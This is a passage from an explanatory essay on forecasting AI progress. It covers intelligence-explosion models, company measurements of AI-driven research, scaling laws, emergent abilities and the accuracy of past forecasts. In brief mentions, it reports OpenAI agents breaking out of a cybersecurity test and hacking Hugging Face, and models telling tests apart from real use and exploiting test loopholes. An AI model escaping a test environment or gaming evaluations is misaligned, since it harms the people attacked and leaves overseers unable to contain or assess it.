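Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, even though AI does all the work and keeps improving. With r = 2, the series adds up to about 41 months, by which time quality would have doubled infinitely many times. That can't happen, so the model must fail before then. Some problems have to be solved in order, and chips can only run so fast. The model is useful for the early doublings and for showing the direction of progress.

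Even if r is below 1, the arrival of AI researchers could still bring rapid change and harm. Suppose millions of them started work at once and the first doubling took one month instead of twelve. With r = 0.7, software would still double four times in less than seven months, becoming sixteen times better before progress faded.

### Estimates of r

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who published in each. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals were wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of them include values below 1.

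Chan and colleagues used these results in a slightly fuller model:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A is software quality and E is research effort. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. In this model, r is λ divided by β. The averages from Ho and Whitfill are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If the first doubling of software quality took 4.5 months, roughly the time better software has recently taken to double training efficiency, each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

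The λ value of 1.40 is questionable because it implies that twice as many researchers get about 2.6 times as much done. Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work, which would put λ below 1. If doubling the workforce only doubled the output and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still fast, so the projection depends much more on whether r exceeds 1.

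The estimates of r could be too high because they come from years when companies were also buying vastly more chips. Some software ideas help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore have come from spending more on chips.

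These estimates could also be too low. Most exclude improvements in post-training and scaffolding. They may also fail to capture the value of having better researchers rather than more of them, since a million mediocre physicists might never have produced what Einstein did.

Nobody knows how to measure software quality for this purpose. If a new method halves the cost of running a model, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. If it makes the model more capable instead, there is no agreed way to decide how many extra researchers that is worth. Economists have also tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an explosion would involve. On this evidence, r could plausibly be above 1, but no particular estimate is reliable.

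### Scarce chips, human tasks and slow training runs

The model with r assumes that more AI researchers always means more research. But AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing uses the same scarce chips that run the researchers. If every serious test needs a large share of a data centre, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so cleverer researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments well. When they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models, substitution was close to zero, much as extra bicycle wheels are useless without more frames. In that case, an intelligence explosion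 based on software alone would be very unlikely.

The same authors thus reached opposite answers after one change in assumptions, with limited data in both cases. The right answer depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models for some purposes, and AI might get better at this. But some ideas that look good in small models disappoint in large ones. This is a factual question, and AI companies probably have records that would help settle it.

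People could also become the bottleneck. If a project consists of steps that must all be done, and AI does 90% of the work instantly while people do the other 10% at their old speed, the project finishes ten times faster and no more. Doubling the number of AIs again would change nothing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out what happens if the share of human-only tasks keeps shrinking. Progress accelerates in the long run only if

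$$\lambda \cdot \min\left(\eta,\ \frac{\mu}{1-\sigma}\right) > \beta$$

Here η is how quickly better software expands the work the chips can do. The fraction is how quickly the remaining human tasks stop delaying everything else. In it, μ reflects how fast those tasks' share shrinks, and σ reflects how easily other work can replace them. The smaller of the two rates determines the pace. Giving AI more computing power does not help when the constraint is a decision only people can make.

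Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more, as long as the entire fifth doubling in the r = 2 column above. Companies can shorten the wait by training more efficiently or improving an existing model through post-training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much time this can save.

### What the AI companies have measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much research its agents do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention.

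A second OpenAI report followed on 18 November. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of work, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

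These success rates can rise even if the agents don't improve, because researchers learn what agents are good at and stop giving them hopeless jobs. OpenAI warned that this may have happened. A doubling in seven months probably reflects both better agents and better delegation. The figures also count only tasks that somebody chose to delegate, so 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does.

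The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers had mixed views of the agents. They complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

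Estimating r requires knowing how much software quality rises when research effort doubles, and the task figures measure neither software quality nor research effort. They do show that the model's starting assumption, that AI supplies all the research effort, is still false, and which tasks keep AI from doing so. If success on serving code stays low while monitoring approaches 100%, the work only humans can do will matter more and more.

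The same November report describes a survey in which OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power, which is a lot for a tool that was in only modest use at the start of the year. The smaller figure for computing power suggests that researchers find chips harder to do without than colleagues, although the question was hypothetical and only about a hundred people answered.

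Better evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which outside evaluators spent 11 weeks examining the company. Their central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the rate of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

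Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

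The data don't support that extrapolation. Research speed could double whether r is above or below 1, because any large new supply of labour would speed research up at first. The costs also give some reason for caution. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, but nobody has reported research speeding up by nearly as much. Still, if METR is roughly right, research feedback has begun well before AI can do all of the research itself.

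### What else could prevent it

Besides diminishing returns, Chalmers lists the obstacle that abilities might not improve together. AI might become extremely good at programming AI, and use this to become better still, while its eyesight or its judgement of people stayed mediocre. The uneven abilities of today's models make this quite believable. Chalmers answers that the improving AI doesn't need every ability itself, as long as it can build systems that have them. For example, a brilliant programmer with poor eyesight can still design a good camera. This answer is strong when a computer can test the result, but weaker for something like wisdom, which nobody knows how to score.

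The remaining obstacles are events and choices. A war or another disaster could halt research, and so could a shortage of energy or money. People might lose interest in building superintelligence, or governments might forbid it. An advanced AI might decline to create a successor, because of how its makers designed it or because a successor would not serve its goals. In 2010 Chalmers thought such choices were the obstacles most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion, though he doubted they could prevent one forever. Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point had told him they thought the government would not block work on superintelligence, because a foreign power might then build it first.

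OpenAI ran into a small version of this problem in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it also restricted research on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved the freed chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

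## Why is it hard to predict what AI research will produce?

Whether AI can keep speeding up its own development depends on research that nobody has done yet. One result is predictable enough for companies to spend billions of dollars on it. A larger model, trained by the same methods on more text, will predict text better, by a roughly known amount. It is much harder to predict what else the model will be able to do.

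### What scaling laws can predict

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss would be about 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a 50% chance, and zero if it always gave it 100%.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that one formula, a scaling law, described the losses well:

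$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can be sure how a sentence that starts "My favourite colour is" will end. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set the size of the penalties, while a and b set how quickly they shrink.

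Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. The first row below applies these figures to Chinchilla, the team's best-known model. Each later row multiplies both the weights and the text by ten, which takes about 100 times as much computing power.

| Weights | Training tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
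| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.12. The second costs 100 times more and lowers it by only 0.06.

Scaling-law fits have held up well over large ranges. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Sarma and colleagues consider scaling laws one of the few informative inputs to AI forecasting.

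The formula's constants are less certain than its general shape. In 2020 a team at OpenAI concluded that developers should spend most of any extra computing power on bigger models. Hoffmann's team later found that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model, and Chinchilla beat a model four times its size that had used the same computing power. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from Hoffmann's graphs and got a floor, E, of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two versions give estimates of Chinchilla's loss that differ by less than 2%, but the newer one leaves about a third less room for improvement.

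A scaling law also assumes that methods stay the same, but methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how long better methods take to halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance: 8, 6 and 7½ months. These estimates are close for this field.

It is less clear where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Those experiments were tiny by commercial standards. According to Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, some improvements harm small models but help large ones, so a developer can discard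 a good idea because the test was too small.

### Why a known loss does not reveal a model's abilities

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that developers could predict a model's loss but not its abilities, a combination they found unusual in engineering. In one of their examples, loss fell smoothly as versions of GPT-3 got larger, but accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose abruptly. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

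A model can learn to add with almost no change in its loss, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from giving those tokens almost no chance to getting them all right. That might lower the overall loss by about 0.000005, which nobody would notice on a graph.

Small drops in a language model's loss can accompany large gains in ability. On a fixed set of test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to OpenAI figures reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a 40% chance and the mathematical model gave it 47%. Few people would guess from those seven percentage points that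 GPT-4 made mistakes in school algebra while the later model does original research, although better post-training also explains part of the difference.

OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but it can't say what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

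### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They found dozens of tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. In a large collection of tests, over 92% of apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two kinds of score, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict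 enough score.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and that one mistake ruins the answer:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 0.5 to 0.8 increases its score only a little, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, half as large an improvement, adds 49 points. Early improvement is even harder to detect on a small test. With 100 questions, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will more often than not score zero, the same as a model with no ability.

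Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the scoring, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because a model's usefulness can jump even if its underlying skill improves smoothly. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, for example. When only complete answers are useful, a score that gives no credit for partial answers measures what the model can do to help its user or harm someone else.

Forecasters could still predict the jump if they knew the steps and could measure very accurately how reliably an agent completes each one. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes a hundred-step task about 5% of the time. At 99%, it would finish about 37% of the time. An error of two percentage points in the forecast for each step is therefore enough to confuse a curiosity with a useful product.

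Later research suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation either. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that training a small model further on a task can reveal an ability that otherwise appears only in bigger models. In some cases this gave warning of abilities in models with up to four times the computing power, which is useful but covers only a short stretch of progress. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time.

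In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues could not predict which capabilities would come next. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that this unpredictability makes every other AI risk worse, because abilities often arrive before experts expect them and before anyone has prepared safeguards.

### New methods

The scaling law doesn't account for what developers do after pretraining, which produced most of OpenAI's progress for about three years. Mowshowitz points out that its models' loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI would have seemed to make almost no progress, even though its models learned to reason through problems step by step and to work as agents during that time.

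*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general scale of capability and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. Scales of this kind use a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never played each other.

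The best score on Epoch AI's version of that scale rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to the research group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. AlphaGo had already relied on reinforcement learning in 2016, but few people foresaw how much it would improve language models once somebody got it working at scale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not targeted. Even a forecaster who knew in 2023 when the speed-up would happen would have had to guess which skills would improve faster.

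The date also varied by company. A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page by a pseudonymous AI writer, argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If so, Anthropic's recent acceleration may come from adopting the same method later, rather than from AI speeding up its own development. The data are sparse, but this possibility is a good reason not to attribute every acceleration to such feedback.

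In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, to estimate how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Nobody knows whether the same is true of the leading companies' private models. If it is, even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would miss about half of the improvement in capability.

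### Abilities that people find after release

A developer can also finish and sell a model without knowing everything it can do. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 that was already on the market and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to their questions. On one set of arithmetic problems, this raised the model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% without changing its weights.

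Tools and scaffolding can have the same effect, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Later users may find better prompts and tools than the testers did, so a test result is a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

Tests may be getting worse at showing even the minimum a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

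Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Some extend the trend in test scores to estimate how long a task AI can complete by itself. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared one such extrapolation with internal data from OpenAI and Google. When agents had to succeed 80% of the time, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The true gap is probably smaller, because real research tasks are messier than test questions and companies may not give agents every task they could do. Even so, an error of that size can move a forecast by years.

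### Money, chips and policy

The future of AI depends partly on decisions that studying AI can't predict, such as whether investors keep paying for it. Suppose a company's computing power grows fourfold each year, and better methods triple what it gets from each chip over the same period. Together, these gains are equivalent to having 12 times as much computing power each year. If the money for more chips ran out but the methods kept improving at the same rate, the company would need about 27 months to make the progress it used to make in a year. The methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers need chips to test them.

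Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power are among the easier things to forecast, since they follow from the economics of hardware. That is true for the next year or two, because the factories and data centres are already under construction. Beyond that, Bengio and colleagues note that shortages of data or energy could slow or even stop progress.

Governments and companies can also change course because of a forecast. If experts warn that AI will soon be able to design a dangerous virus, and a government then restricts the training of such models, the warning may turn out to be wrong because the government acted on it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, invites this kind of response in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants companies to agree on limits to pretraining loss and not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

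Such a limit would make the loss easier to predict, but it might not make AI more predictable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also show that loss and ability are only loosely connected. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur.

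### Secrecy, and the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Outsiders have to forecast with old information. OpenAI's loss started falling much faster in early 2026, but the company didn't publish its figures until 22 November, so for about nine months the public debated whether AI was accelerating without one of the most important facts. Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges that companies rarely share such data. Pachocki says this is because the figures show competitors where a company stands.

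Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's software. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

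Scaling laws suggested that the loss would fall more slowly every year if computing power grew at a steady rate and methods stayed the same. In the table of predicted losses, each hundredfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before. For the loss to fall faster instead, the computing power used for training must have increased sharply, or the methods must have become much better.

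The commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated ideas and unused computing power within a few months.

OpenAI's numbers partly support this. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08, more than three years' worth of progress at the supposedly normal rate of 0.022 a year. That rate is low because it averages one large early improvement with a long stall. From GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the model at 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, which is about double the earlier rate, not seven times.

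Measurement could also explain some of the pattern. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Loss is an average per token, and larger tokens are harder to predict. The change came too early to explain a break in 2026, but unless OpenAI corrected for it, the larger tokens may have hidden some progress and made the stall look worse.

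Two more facts point towards catching up. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear and did not follow a stall. METR also found no matching break in general measures of capability. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer, which affects test scores but not loss.

A burst of progress from catching up would soon fade, but one from research feedback or a lasting improvement in methods would continue. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. The published figures are consistent with either explanation, and OpenAI's next few models will be better evidence than any further analysis of the last 13. Even full access to the data might not settle the question, because Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same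 organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

### Is prediction impossible in principle?

All these obstacles are practical, and better data or more openness would reduce them. The philosopher Karl Popper made a more sweeping argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods. Anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it.

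The middle step holds for the content of a discovery. Anyone who could have fully described the transformer in 2010 would have invented it then, seven years early. But forecasters rarely need to know the content. Mathematicians have known for more than 160 years exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish, and many have expected one, without knowing how the proof would work. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without knowing what the network would learn in order to reach it. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

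His argument is therefore strongest against forecasts of the direction research will take. People can give a rough date for a goal they can describe, such as an AI that does a freelancer's job, but not for an idea nobody has had yet. Reasoning models show how much one new method can change.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, applied a similar argument to superintelligence itself in a 2019 paper. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

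The word "all" is important here. A beginner can predict some of a chess master's moves, for example when the master has only one legal move. And a beginner who can't predict the rest can still predict the result. The standard rating system in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where d is the difference in rating, a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A master rated 1,600 points above a beginner should score 0.9999. The beginner has no idea how the game will go and can be almost certain how it will end.

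Yampolskiy's argument therefore rules out predicting every action a superintelligence will take, but not making useful predictions about it. People can also limit what it does without predicting it, just as the rules of chess limit a master's moves. A mathematician who couldn't have foreseen a machine's proof can still check it with Lean, a proof checker.

The chess comparison depends on knowing that the master wants to win. A spectator who bets on the master will lose the bet if the master has decided to let a child win. Developers choose the rewards that shape an AI system, but they can't yet reliably read its goals from its weights. They might be confident that a superintelligence would achieve its goal and still be badly wrong about what that goal was.

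## How accurate have forecasts of AI been, and what do forecasters expect now?

People have been predicting when AI will reach human level for more than sixty years. The famous mistakes of the 20th century were predictions that it would happen too soon. Since 2021, people forecasting the answers to precise questions about AI have more often given dates that were too late, in mathematics by decades.

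### Dates that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 the best commercial AI programs followed handwritten rules for one narrow job, such as checking that a customer's computer order included all the right parts. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

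Many of their colleagues were more careful. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. Almost nobody chose ten years or less, and the largest group chose more than fifty. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. People remember the boldest predictions that failed, which makes AI researchers look more reckless than most of them were.

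AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September it had settled five of them and counted four as misses. The misses were predictions by Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Altman thought AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei thought AI would be writing 90% of code. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025.

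Five predictions chosen because they were made loudly are weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to arrive within six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has a reason to favor this finding, but he also marks down his own forecasts.

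The State of AI Report, published annually by investors, graded its own predictions and likewise found that its misses were more about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 it had happened. Being wrong by a few years can still do real damage; for example, a hospital that had taken Hinton's advice would have been short of radiologists in 2021.

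### Benchmarks that fell ahead of schedule

It is easier to score a forecast when everyone has agreed beforehand what would count as right. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest with prizes on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters had to predict the best score on four benchmarks in each of the next four Junes. The first results came in 2022:

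| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

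The best MATH score was about 7% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold. A Google model nearly reached that score in 2022, three years early. But forecasters overestimated how quickly systems would get better at avoiding being fooled by altered pictures.

The forecasting website may have contributed to the errors. One participant, in a comment on Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting one year in*, noted that Hypermind limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. A wider range might have covered the MMLU result. But the participant was 90% sure that, even with a wider range, they would have given a MATH score as high as the actual one less than a 5% chance.

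Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were much better. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. He had therefore given a 41% chance to a MATH score lower than the real one, which put the outcome close to the middle of his range. A careful forecaster was able to adjust after one bad year, at least when forecasting twelve months ahead.

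Looking further ahead is harder. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the chances they gave to what later happened in AI:

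| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How badly these forecasters did depends on their calibration, or how closely the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20 events a 10% chance each, about two should happen. If eight happen, her probabilities were too low. If none happen, that proves little, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see this 12% of the time. A single surprise also proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes occur.

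If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But they weren't independent, because rapid progress in language models would raise all four results at once. The forecasters may therefore have made one large mistake rather than four.

That mistake doesn't seem to come from general caution about technology, because the same people were far too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The machines actually captured 0.01 million.

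Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median answer was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these short-run questions and people's views about the risks humanity faces by 2100, so a good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is weak evidence that someone is right about superintelligence.

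### How surveys of experts work

Most widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from surveys in which experts estimate when some broad goal will be reached. The answers depend heavily on who replies. Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human:

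| Group | Share who answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 2040 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 |

The date usually quoted from this survey is 2040, the median of all the answers. That was also the median among the AGI conference-goers, who made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. The median among the most cited authors was 2050. The two groups differed more on the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, which the AGI group put at 90% and the most cited authors put at 50%.

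In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part, a total of 2,778 researchers. Response rates were similar across most of the groups the organisers compared, so this survey probably avoided the imbalance of the earlier one. The organisers could not easily check whether researchers with strong feelings about the future of AI were more likely to respond.

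Forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their combined answer was 2116.

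Those dates are 69 years apart, although the questions are nearly the same. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. One likely reason for the gap is that the second group had just thought about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. It is harder to imagine AI working as a surgeon than to imagine it doing "every task". The two answers are inconsistent, so at least one of the dates must badly misrepresent what researchers believe.

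Smaller changes to the question also affect forecasts. An organiser can ask for the year when the chance reaches 50%, or name a year and ask for the chance. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in framing can move the date by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

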